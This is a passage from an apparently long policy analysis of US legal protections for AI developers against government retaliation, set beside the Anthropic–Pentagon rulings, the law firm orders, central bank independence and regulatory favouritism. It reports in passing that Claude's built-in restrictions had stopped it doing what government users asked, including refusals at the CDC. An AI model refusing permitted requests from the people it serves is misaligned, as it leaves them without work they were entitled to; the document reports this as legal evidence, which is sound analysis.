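Contractors have a weaker form of this protection. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) concerned a Kansas rubbish hauler who criticised the county board and then lost his contract with it. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment limits the government's power to end a contract over the contractor's speech, but it told judges to weigh the contractor's rights against the government's interest in running its services well, which is known as the Pickering test. The Court did not decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection, so a developer may have no claim if an agency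 never hires it because of its speech.

Officials can also hurt a company through its business partners. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten those others with regulatory action to punish the group's speech. If a developer learned that an official had privately told cloud companies to stop hosting its models, it could use this rule against the official. But it might not win damages. In 2025, an appeals court dismissed the damages claim against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

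Due process concerns how the government reached its decision. Before taking away a protected right, officials normally have to tell the company why and let it respond, unless the matter is urgent. Damage to a company's reputation doesn't trigger this duty by itself, but it can if the company also loses a legal benefit, such as the right to compete for federal contracts.

Finally, under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". This includes decisions that ignore an important part of the problem or contradict the agency's own evidence, and some that rest on a false justification. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was contrived. This ground is useful when the real motive is hidden, because a developer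 can win without proving that officials disliked its speech.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued on March 9 over the president's order to all agencies, Hegseth's announcement about military contractors and the formal designation under a 2011 procurement law. Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27.

The government argued that the dispute involved only a negotiation over contract terms, not speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had publicly defended its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and a company doesn't lose its right to speak on such a subject by negotiating about it. The government did not dispute that its actions would deter others from speaking.

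Lin relied mainly on the government's own words as evidence of its motive. The whole official justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the risk had increased partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's announcement attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

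The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. But the military had accepted the same two restrictions for two years, during which it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and praised its work. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public.

Lin also held that the Pickering test did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract and was trying to make an example of Anthropic to other companies. She would have ruled against the government even under that test. When she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unlawful, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

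The designation failed on other grounds too. The 2011 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, not open disagreement about terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access or change a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The government then pointed instead to the risk that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin noted that the same risk applies to many technology suppliers.

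Officials had also skipped steps that Congress and the department's own rules require. They did not tell Congress what milder measures they had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

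Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and the ruling left the department free to choose another AI supplier.

### The Washington ruling

The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under that law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

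The 2018 law is broader because it covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains how heavily the decision relied on those verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the decision depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*".

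On that reading, the Pentagon could easily make its case. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

Lin had given similar evidence less weight. The best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation arose from an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

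| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement law | 2011 law on national security systems | 2018 law on information technology |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must there be hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Actions reviewed | Presidential order, Hegseth's announcement and formal designation | Exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Deference on security | Owed, but the government had no concrete basis for its fear | Decisive in judging the department's assessment of risk |
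| Main reason for the exclusion | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who work by deception, and warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable is by definition a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

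The text supports the majority in one respect, because "any person" is plainly wider than "an adversary". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the majority's reading on practical grounds, arguing that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation without meaning any harm. A commander whose software won't carry out an order has the same problem whatever the supplier's motive. But Henderson's warning is especially serious for AI companies, because frontier developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. If declining to allow a use counts as a supply chain risk, a defence secretary could probably make a case against any of them and choose which one to exclude.

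### Was the dispute about speech or contract terms?

The two courts also disagreed about motive, which a difference between statutes cannot explain. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but in a passage that Reason quotes, it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a large contract in 2025. The department also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Henderson did not reach the question of motive because she thought the exclusion was unlawful anyway.

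The timing can't settle the matter, because Anthropic's final refusal on February 26 was also a public criticism of the department's position. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier is the best evidence for the majority, because it suggests that accepting the term would have avoided the label, no matter how much the company had said in public. Michael's email about a deal being close also fits this account, because it supports the claim that officials cared about the contract, though it undermines the claim that they feared sabotage.

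The breadth of the measures points the other way, though less clearly than it first seems. Banning Claude from civilian agencies looks like punishment, but it may have been punishment only for refusing the contract term, since Hegseth had threatened a government-wide ban if Anthropic refused. Michael's memo is better evidence that speech played a part. It lists Anthropic's contract terms as one reason for the increased risk and the company's conduct in the press as another, so officials apparently had both in mind.

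When the government has mixed motives, the result depends largely on who has to prove what. Lin found that speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, so the government had to prove that it would have done the same to a company that had refused quietly. No such company existed, and the government could not meet that burden. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link, so the government never had to meet it there. Given Michael's memo, Lin's approach seems closer to the legal test. However, she was judging a much wider set of measures, and a contract dispute explains the narrow exclusion better than it explains the others.

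Under both rulings, even the D.C. Circuit's, the First Amendment protects a developer's advocacy about AI safety. The developer has much less protection when it acts on that advocacy. Publishing an essay against autonomous weapons is speech, but a company that refuses to sell its model for them is also taking a position in a negotiation, and under the September ruling the government may exclude it for that.

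### Where the appeals stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The 2018 law lets him delay notice when a security need is urgent, so part of the dispute is whether the need was urgent in this case.

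In August, the same court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a company it had labelled a "Chinese military company", notice and a chance to respond before the label took effect. That decision may help Anthropic, and Lin relied on it in her ruling. It would be odd if a company accused of ties to the Chinese military had a stronger right to advance notice than an American company, although the two cases arose under different statutes.

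The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. This is a small number, and full-court rehearings are rare.

In California, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal the August judgment too. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin, two appeals courts would disagree about why the Pentagon acted against the same company in the same week, giving the Supreme Court a reason to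 hear the dispute.

### What litigation delivered

The March injunction came 27 days after the president's order, which is fast for a court. It stopped the ban on civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The lawsuit also forced the government to say what the supply chain risk label meant. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists assurances that Justice Department lawyers gave the California court, including that military contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Hegseth had announced that they could not, and the government later conceded that his wider ban had no legal basis.

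The California court entered final judgment six months after the president's order. The D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite its case but still took 200 days from filing to decision. Under the Pentagon's original schedule, the deadline for removing Claude from military systems would have passed about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. SupplyChainBrain reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They refused because the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" while the country was in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court that weighs one company's losses against a war will nearly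 always leave the restriction in place until it rules.

The California judgment left part of the Pentagon's label in place. Lin struck down the designation under the 2011 law, but she had no jurisdiction over the exclusion under the 2018 law, which remained in force. A government that uses two statutes can therefore lose completely under one and still exclude the supplier under the other.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but its documented losses are smaller. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the measures. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed out that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction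 was already protecting the company by then. For the same reason, nobody knows how accurate Anthropic's estimate was.

Anthropic is unlikely to recover whatever it did lose. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts cancel official decisions but not award damages for them. Customers may also be slow to return. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, although the exclusion doesn't require them to go that far. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* adds that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department.

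### Fighting and settling: the law firm cases

In spring 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against several large law firms, citing their past clients, the lawyers they had hired and their diversity policies. The orders threatened the firms' security clearances, their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued: Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Each won a permanent injunction in the trial court within about three months of the order against it. A different judge decided each case, and two of the four judges were appointed by a Republican president. The government appealed all four rulings to the D.C. Circuit.

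These cases were easier to win than Anthropic's. The orders themselves named the clients and lawyers the president objected to, and there was no contract negotiation to suggest another motive.

Yet nine other firms made deals with the White House, promising a total of about $940 million in free legal work for causes it supported. Paul Weiss settled within a week of the order against it, and the president withdrew the order. The other eight had no order against them when they settled. If firms full of litigators settled despite having a strong case, a good chance of winning in court is not enough to make a company resist. A firm that depends on clients with business before the government can lose them before the court rules, and a favorable ruling doesn't bring them back.

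Frontier developers have similar reasons to settle. The law firms agreed to do free legal work, but a developer might agree to drop a safety limit on its models, and no court ruling would show that it had done so under pressure.

Careful officials can also make a lawsuit much harder to win. In a 2026 case about federal employees' unions, the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim because the hostile remarks were in talking points that accompanied an executive order, not in the order itself, which had a legitimate security rationale. Lin distinguished that case because the attacks on Anthropic appeared in the challenged actions themselves. She would have had far less evidence of retaliation if an official had written a dry memo about reliability and posted nothing.

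Courts have even less to review when the pressure takes other forms. OpenAI could hardly have sued over a request to delay GPT-5.6, since it was formally free to refuse. A binding export order is also hard to challenge, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on constitutional claims to challenge the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government lifted that order after 18 days, before a court was likely to reach a final judgment.

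## What does the evidence on central banks show?

Unlike a lawsuit, which comes after the harm, insulation aims to keep politicians out of individual decisions from the start. Central banks are the best-studied example. Countries with more independent central banks have often had lower inflation, but the link is weaker than it looked in the early 1990s. Legal protection did not stop Richard Nixon from pressing the Federal Reserve for easier money before an election. For AI oversight, supervising individual banks is a better guide than setting interest rates.

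### The commitment problem

A central bank can temporarily raise output and employment by letting prices rise faster than people expected. Firms and workers have already agreed wages, so labour becomes cheap and firms hire more. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that leaving policy to policymakers' discretion can lead to bad long-run results, which for monetary policy means higher inflation. Barro and Gordon (2019), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, a reprint of a 1983 paper, added that people who understand the policymaker's aims cannot be surprised repeatedly.

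A small model shows the logic. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expect, and y the output gap, which is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. Only surprise inflation moves output:

y = π − πᵉ

Society dislikes inflation and would like output to be k percent above normal. Its loss is

L = ½ [π² + λ(y − k)²]

where λ is the weight it puts on output. The policymaker takes expectations as given and chooses the inflation rate with the smallest loss, which is

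π = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ)

Now let λ = 0.5 and k = 4. If people expect no inflation, the policymaker does best by creating 1.33%, which reduces the loss from 4 to about 2.7. But people can work this out, so they will not expect zero. If they expect 1.33%, the best choice becomes 1.78%, and so on. The process stops at λk, or 2%, because a policymaker who faces that expectation has no reason to go higher. Inflation then surprises nobody, so output and employment are no higher than normal, and the loss is 6.

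A promise of zero inflation would not help if people doubted it. If they expected 2% inflation and the policymaker delivered zero, output would fall 2% below normal and the loss would rise to 9.

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving this problem by giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. With λ = 0.1, the same calculation gives inflation of 0.4%. The loss, measured by society's preferences, is then 4.08, almost as low as if the government could commit to zero inflation. This works only if politicians cannot overrule or dismiss the banker when low inflation becomes inconvenient, which is the basic economic argument for central bank independence.

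However, Rogoff's banker does too little to stabilize output. Suppose an unexpected shock cuts output by 3%. A policymaker who shares society's preferences would offset a third of it and leave output 2% below normal, but the inflation-averse banker would leave it 2.7% below. Hansen reports a similar real-world pattern in *The Economic Consequences of Banking Crises*. Banking crises raise unemployment more where the central bank is more independent, which Hansen blames on a narrow focus on inflation.

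Reputation can achieve part of the same effect without a law. In Barro and Gordon (1983), *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, the policymaker and the public deal with each other repeatedly, and the result lies between full discretion and the ideal rule. It moves closer to discretion when the policymaker cares less about the future, and a politician with an election a few months away is a fairly clear example.

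### How economists measure independence

The most widely used index of central bank independence comes from Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, who scored central bank laws in 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) describes how the index combines sixteen features of the law into a number between zero and one.

| What the law covers | Weight | Closest equivalent in AI oversight |
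|---|---|---|
| Limits on lending to the government | 50% | None |
| Appointment and dismissal of the governor | 20% | Appointment and dismissal of the agency's head |
| Who makes policy | 15% | Who decides on tests and restrictions |
| The bank's objectives | 15% | The agency's legal mandate |

Half of the score has no equivalent in AI oversight, because a model tester does not lend money to the treasury. Protection against dismissal, which dominates the American legal debate, is only part of an item worth a fifth of the score.

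Later researchers have extended the index. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) covers 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. Garriga found that 441 of more than 1,100 laws changing central banks affected their independence. The countries missing from earlier datasets tended to have less independent banks, so older studies probably overstated how common independence was. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) covers 155 countries, with data going back to 1923, and uses 42 criteria.

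Central banks' legal independence is still rising overall. The IMFS, a research institute in Frankfurt, cites Romelli's count of 35 reforms since 2016 that increased it and seven that reduced it (IMFS 2026). Garriga puts more weight on the reductions, which have been numerous over the past two decades.

Two careful readers can score the same statute differently. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a comparison of two early indices across 17 countries, in which about a third of the values on shared criteria were open to dispute. The indices disagreed for nearly 60% of the countries on whether the central bank could legally buy debt directly from the government. Modern indices still give some banks strikingly different scores, according to Eijffinger and de Haan's *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (2026). Anyone who ranked AI agencies in the same way would have fewer laws to read and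 no established practice for interpreting them.

### Independence and inflation

The best-known result comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared 16 rich countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks had higher and more variable inflation. Political control had little visible effect on growth or unemployment. The model predicts this, since discretion brings inflation and no lasting gain in output. The result also made independence look like a way to reduce inflation without hurting growth or employment, and governments around the world adopted it over the next two decades.

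But a correlation among 16 countries cannot show that central bank independence causes low inflation. Germans, for example, may have had both low inflation and an independent central bank because they hated inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* says more generally that the studies may have found only the immediate reason for low inflation and missed the underlying one.

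Adam Posen developed this into a theory in the 1990s, arguing that a central bank can resist inflation only if a powerful constituency, usually the financial sector, wants it to. On this view, the law reflects a political balance that already exists. Rogoff, whose model did much to support the case for independence, made a similar point in 2019, writing that "the letter of the law has little meaning if political support is lacking" (quoted in The Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*).

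The correlation is also fragile. Cukierman and colleagues found that inflation in developing countries had no clear relation to central banks' legal independence but was related to the turnover of their governors, which suggests that how governors were treated in practice mattered more there than their legal protections. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that even the original relationship weakened once they accounted for factors such as openness to trade and government deficits. Garriga's earlier *Central Bank Independence in the World* added almost 100 countries that researchers had usually overlooked, and found that the results depended heavily on which countries were in the sample.

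### Why reform works in some countries and not in others

Acemoglu and colleagues try to explain this uneven record. In their model, a lobby pays a politician to adopt a policy that harms the public, such as printing money to fund favours. Central bank reform makes the policy less attractive to the politician, so the lobby has to pay more. The increase depends on c, which measures, from zero to one, how closely elections, courts and other checks tie the politician to the public's interest. If the reform makes the policy one unit worse for the politician, the lobby must pay an extra 1/(1 − c), because a constrained politician gets less use out of the money.

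With no checks, the extra payment is one unit, and the lobby may pay it. With c at 0.5, it is two units, which may be more than the lobby will pay. With very strong checks, the lobby would not have bought the policy even before the reform, so the reform has little left to prevent. Reform should therefore have the most effect when checks are moderate.

A test of this covered 52 countries from 1972 to 2005, grouped by the constitutional limits on their executives, and compared each country's inflation before and after a major reform. Among the 40 countries that reformed, inflation in the middle group fell by about 24 percentage points, calculated at the sample's average rate of 58% a year. Episodes of extreme inflation pull that average far above the median of 8%, so the figure is a poor guide to a typical country. Inflation barely changed in countries with strong limits. Britain fits this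 pattern, since its inflation was already low when the Bank of England became independent.

The results for the weak group are less clear. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, and inflation later soared anyway. Reform had no immediate effect in the weak group, but some long-run estimates suggest that inflation fell there too. Sorting countries by the rule of law instead produced the same pattern. This evidence does not establish the popular claim that independence is useless where courts are weak. An older study by Philip Keefer and David Stasavage, however, found that independence was associated with higher inflation unless a country had enough checks and balances.

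None of this proves that the reforms caused the declines. In Bolivia, Chile and Greece, inflation had started to fall before the central bank became independent, and Argentina had pegged its currency to the dollar shortly before its reform. Acemoglu and colleagues call their results correlations.

*Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, a more recent European Central Bank paper on 155 countries, finds that reforms had the strongest effects in democracies. It looks at monetary discipline and credibility, so it does not directly contradict the earlier study of inflation. Larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect, and they achieved more in countries that had not reversed earlier reforms. Ten years is long compared with the life of a frontier model, and longer than two full US presidential terms.

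A successful reform may also move the problem somewhere else, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the seesaw effect. In the 1970s, Colombia's president, Misael Pastrana, could direct the central bank to give easy credit to chosen firms and sectors. By the mid-1990s the bank was independent, so President Ernesto Samper, who also needed political support, used public spending instead, including pay rises for state employees. Across the sample, government spending tended to rise in the middle group after reform, though this result is less robust than the one on inflation.

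### Pressure on legally independent banks

Politicians can pressure a central bank without changing its statute, for example by phoning the governor. To measure how often this happens, Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used regular country reports by two economic research firms. For each of 118 central banks in each quarter, Binder recorded whether the reports mentioned government pressure and whether the bank was resisting or giving in.

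About 10% of the central banks faced reported political pressure in an average year between 2010 and 2018. In a summary that runs to early 2019, Binder reports that 39% had faced it at least once since 2010. In over 90% of cases, politicians wanted looser monetary policy. Pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Legal independence was not reliably associated with less pressure, but countries with more checks and balances had fewer reports of pressure.

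This evidence is fairly discouraging for anyone hoping to solve the problem with a statute. However, the method probably understates the law's effect. A government that can legally give its central bank orders has no need to pressure it, and if the bank obeys, analysts have no dispute to report. Some banks with weak legal protection may therefore appear free of pressure because they cannot resist it.

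Politicians also have several ways around a legal protection. The model in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* predicts that populists will often subdue a nominally independent bank without changing its legal status. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, in *Populism and central bank independence*, find that populism erodes central banks' legal independence, but without dismissals of governors. Neither paper makes dismissal the main danger. Some governments do dismiss governors, as Turkey's president has repeatedly done, but a rule against dismissal leaves the other routes open.

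### Nixon and the Federal Reserve

The best-documented American case is Richard Nixon's campaign for easier money before the 1972 election. Nixon blamed tight money for his loss to John F. Kennedy in 1960. In January 1970, Arthur Burns, Nixon's friend and White House adviser, became chair of the Federal Reserve. At the swearing-in, Nixon said he respected Burns's independence but joked that he hoped Burns would independently conclude that "my views are the ones that should be followed".

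*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses Nixon's secret recordings and the private diary of Fed chair Arthur Burns to document Nixon's pressure on Burns. In March 1971 Burns wrote, "I am convinced that the President will do anything to be reelected." That autumn he received a stern letter telling him to expand the money supply. In February 1972 Nixon told an adviser, "War is going to be declared if he doesn't come around some."

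Policy did loosen. In the last quarter of 1971, interest rates were more than 1.5 percentage points lower than economic conditions would suggest, by an earlier estimate that Drechsel uses. Burns's colleagues noticed, and 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the Fed's policy committee before the election were for tighter money. After the election, 12 of 17 were for easier money. The committee did not stop Burns, but its dissents left a record that a single agency head would not have left.

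There is no proof that Burns gave in. The diary contains reassurances to Nixon about the money supply but no admission of a favour. Robert Hetzel, a historian of the Fed, instead attributes the easy money to Burns's sincere belief that inflation came from causes such as union power, which made easy money seem harmless. Both explanations could be true, since Burns would have found it easier to oblige a friend if he thought it would do no damage.

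To measure how political pressure on the Fed affects the economy, Drechsel counted contacts between presidents and Fed officials in presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016. There were more than 800, including 160 under Nixon and six under Bill Clinton. A contact need not involve pressure, because a president may want advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore used a statistical model of contacts, interest rates, prices, output and public finances to try to separate political pressure from everything else. Drechsel defines a pressure shock as one that increases contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and assumes that pressure explains more of the spike in contacts in late 1971 than all other causes combined.

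Ten extra contacts in one quarter were associated with interest rates about one percentage point lower and prices about 4% higher after several years. Nixon and Burns had 34 contacts in the second half of 1971. Drechsel scales up the 4% effect to estimate that half as much pressure, or 17 contacts over six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade. There was no clear gain in output or employment. US prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so even Nixon's full pressure would explain only part of that inflation.

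These numbers are uncertain. The method assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so only the later rise is a finding. The margins of error are wide, and without the assumption about 1971 the long-run effect on prices is close to zero and very imprecise, so the result depends heavily on reading that episode correctly. Handlan (2024), commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion*, raised the many other shocks of the 1970s. Drechsel replies that a general inflation shock in 1971, estimated without the data on contacts, produces only a brief rise in prices. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gives results similar to the main ones.

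Nixon did all this without changing the law or removing anyone. Fed governors had for-cause removal protection, which is at issue in *Trump v. Cook*, but it could not protect the Fed from a chair who wanted to please the president. For AI oversight, the choice of the agency's head may matter as much as the rules for dismissing them.

### What carries over to AI

The commitment problem does have a counterpart in AI. A government that wants companies to report hazards can promise not to punish them for it, but officials may still be tempted to punish a company whose report embarrasses them. The company can foresee this, so it stays silent, even though both sides might have gained from a believable promise. Letting someone who does not share the officials' embarrassment decide whether to punish makes the promise easier to believe, much as Rogoff's banker makes a promise of low inflation easier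 to believe.

However, politicians may not give up the power to retaliate against AI developers as readily as many of them gave up control of interest rates. In the inflation model, politicians gain nothing from inflation once the public expects it, so a far-sighted politician has good reason to give up control. But retaliation works better when companies expect it, because critics then fall silent without anyone having to act. A president who wants that silence therefore loses something by insulating an AI agency.

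Central banks also have a goal that outsiders can measure. Governments publish inflation figures every month, so an elected government can set the target, let the bank choose how to reach it, and see whether it did. Some laws also let ministers openly override the bank. Eijffinger and de Haan argue that accountability should include sanctions for central banks that miss their objectives. AI oversight has no agreed measure of success. A year without a disaster may be the result of good testing or luck, and no one can observe the harm that an unreleased model would have done. An AI agency with a central bank's independence would therefore be much harder to hold to account.

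Central banks and AI overseers also have different tools. Interest rates affect all borrowers, so a president who bullies the Fed cannot get cheap loans for friends alone. Pastrana could favour particular firms because Colombia's central bank also handed out credit. AI oversight resembles that older kind of central banking because it makes decisions about one company at a time. Politicians nearly always want looser monetary policy, but they may want strict AI tests for a critic and lenient ones for an ally. A study that measured only whether politicians wanted stricter or looser AI oversight could therefore find no pattern.

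If Posen's argument also applies to an AI agency, the agency would need defenders, and it is unclear who they would be. Savers and lenders all lose from surprise inflation, which gives a central bank many potential allies. But when the government excludes one AI developer, that developer's competitors may win its customers and so profit from the unfair treatment in the short run, even though they have a long-run interest in fair treatment.

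The seesaw effect is an even more immediate problem. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under procurement law, and the Commerce Department restricted its models through export controls. Neither action required an adverse finding from CAISI, the testing centre. Making CAISI fully independent would not have removed either power, and a president who could no longer influence its tests would have had more reason to use those powers.

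Bank supervision is the closer comparison. Supervisors examine one bank at a time, largely in confidence and with considerable discretion, and they deal with the same bank for years. Feldman's evidence that banks held back complaints for fear of retaliation comes from the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks. The Fed was formally independent of the president, but the banks feared the supervisors themselves, so keeping politicians out would not have reassured them.

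Bank supervisors also have a commitment problem, as Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* points out. A government can promise never to rescue a reckless bank, but when a large one is about to fail, a rescue may look better than a crisis. Banks that expect a rescue take more risks. An AI agency would face the same problem if it threatened to withdraw a model that hospitals and government offices relied on.

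We can conclude little about supervision from the evidence on inflation. The Cukierman index rates a central bank's independence in monetary policy and lending to the government, so a bank can score high however little protection its examiners have when they judge a politically connected bank. Supervisors can check their judgements against capital ratios and a long history of bank failures, while AI testers have very few comparable measures and very little history of failures to use.

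## Do politicians use regulators to reward friends and punish opponents?

Economists have looked for political bias in officials' decisions about individual companies, such as tariff exemptions, fraud penalties and bank closures. Companies with political connections usually do better in these decisions. Evidence that officials punish companies for backing the other side is much scarcer, and the clearest comes from one study of tariffs.

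### Tariff exemptions

In 2018 and 2019, the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on about $550 billion a year of Chinese goods. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which is part of the president's executive office, to exempt a product. The official criteria were whether the tariff would harm American interests, whether substitutes were available outside China, and whether the product was important to China's industrial strategy.

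*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,015 applications for tariff exemptions from publicly traded companies, of which USTR approved 14.6%. The researchers measured each company's political leanings by the donations of its political action committee (PAC), which collects money from people such as employees and shareholders. They used donations from the 2016 election cycle, before anyone knew about the tariffs, so companies could not have given the money to get exemptions. They adjusted statistically for differences such as company size, profitability, industry and type of product.

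A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans was associated with a 3.94-percentage-point higher chance of approval, and the same increase in donations to Democrats with a 3.40-point lower chance. From the average of 14.6%, the chance would rise to about 18.5% or fall to about 11.2%. These are model estimates, not the actual approval rates of each party's donors, which would be hard to compare because 76% of donors' applications came from companies that gave to both parties.

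The penalty for donating to Democrats is the important result. Well-connected companies may do better simply because they explain their case well to officials, which could account for the smaller benefit that Fotak and colleagues found from lobbying, but not for the penalty. The penalty also remained when the researchers excluded Republican-leaning states, compared companies within the same state, and adjusted for number of employees. They could still have missed some difference between the two parties' donors. Companies that gave to Trump's inauguration did no better than others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply bought favours.

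The official criteria still mattered. USTR almost never exempted products important to China's industrial strategy. A substitute available outside China reduced an application's chances by 3.3 points. A fairly large difference in political donations therefore mattered about as much as one of the government's own criteria.

Fotak and colleagues found no political effect in a second programme, for steel and aluminium. The Commerce Department ran it and posted applications for public comment, while an inspector general, an internal watchdog, oversaw the work. Commerce is a cabinet department with no legal independence from the president, so independence cannot explain the difference between the programmes. Openness and oversight may have helped. But Commerce approved 89% of the 14,671 applications in the sample, which left little room for favouritism.

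All this evidence comes from one administration. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Fotak and colleagues wrote that they were only then obtaining data on exemptions under President Biden. In February 2026, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Chris Van Hollen, alleged that the second Trump administration had created a closed-door process that mainly helped politically connected companies, according to OPB's *Trump grants tariff breaks to ‘politically connected’ companies, Senate Democrats say* (2026). Nobody has yet tested that claim the way Fotak and colleagues tested the earlier programme.

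Tariff exemptions are also an imprecise way to reward or punish a particular company, because each one covers every company that imports the product. An official making a decision about an AI model can help or hurt its developer alone.

### Fraud cases, mergers and failing banks

Regulators can also favour a company by leaving it alone. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, studied the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Companies with long-term political connections through donations and lobbying were less likely to face enforcement, and they paid lower penalties when they did. Donations worked best when they went to politicians well placed to pressure the SEC. According to the International Business Times, the sample consisted of companies that had corrected their accounts between 1996 and 2006, which often prompts an investigation.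 An extra $1 million in PAC donations over five years was associated with half the chance of prosecution.

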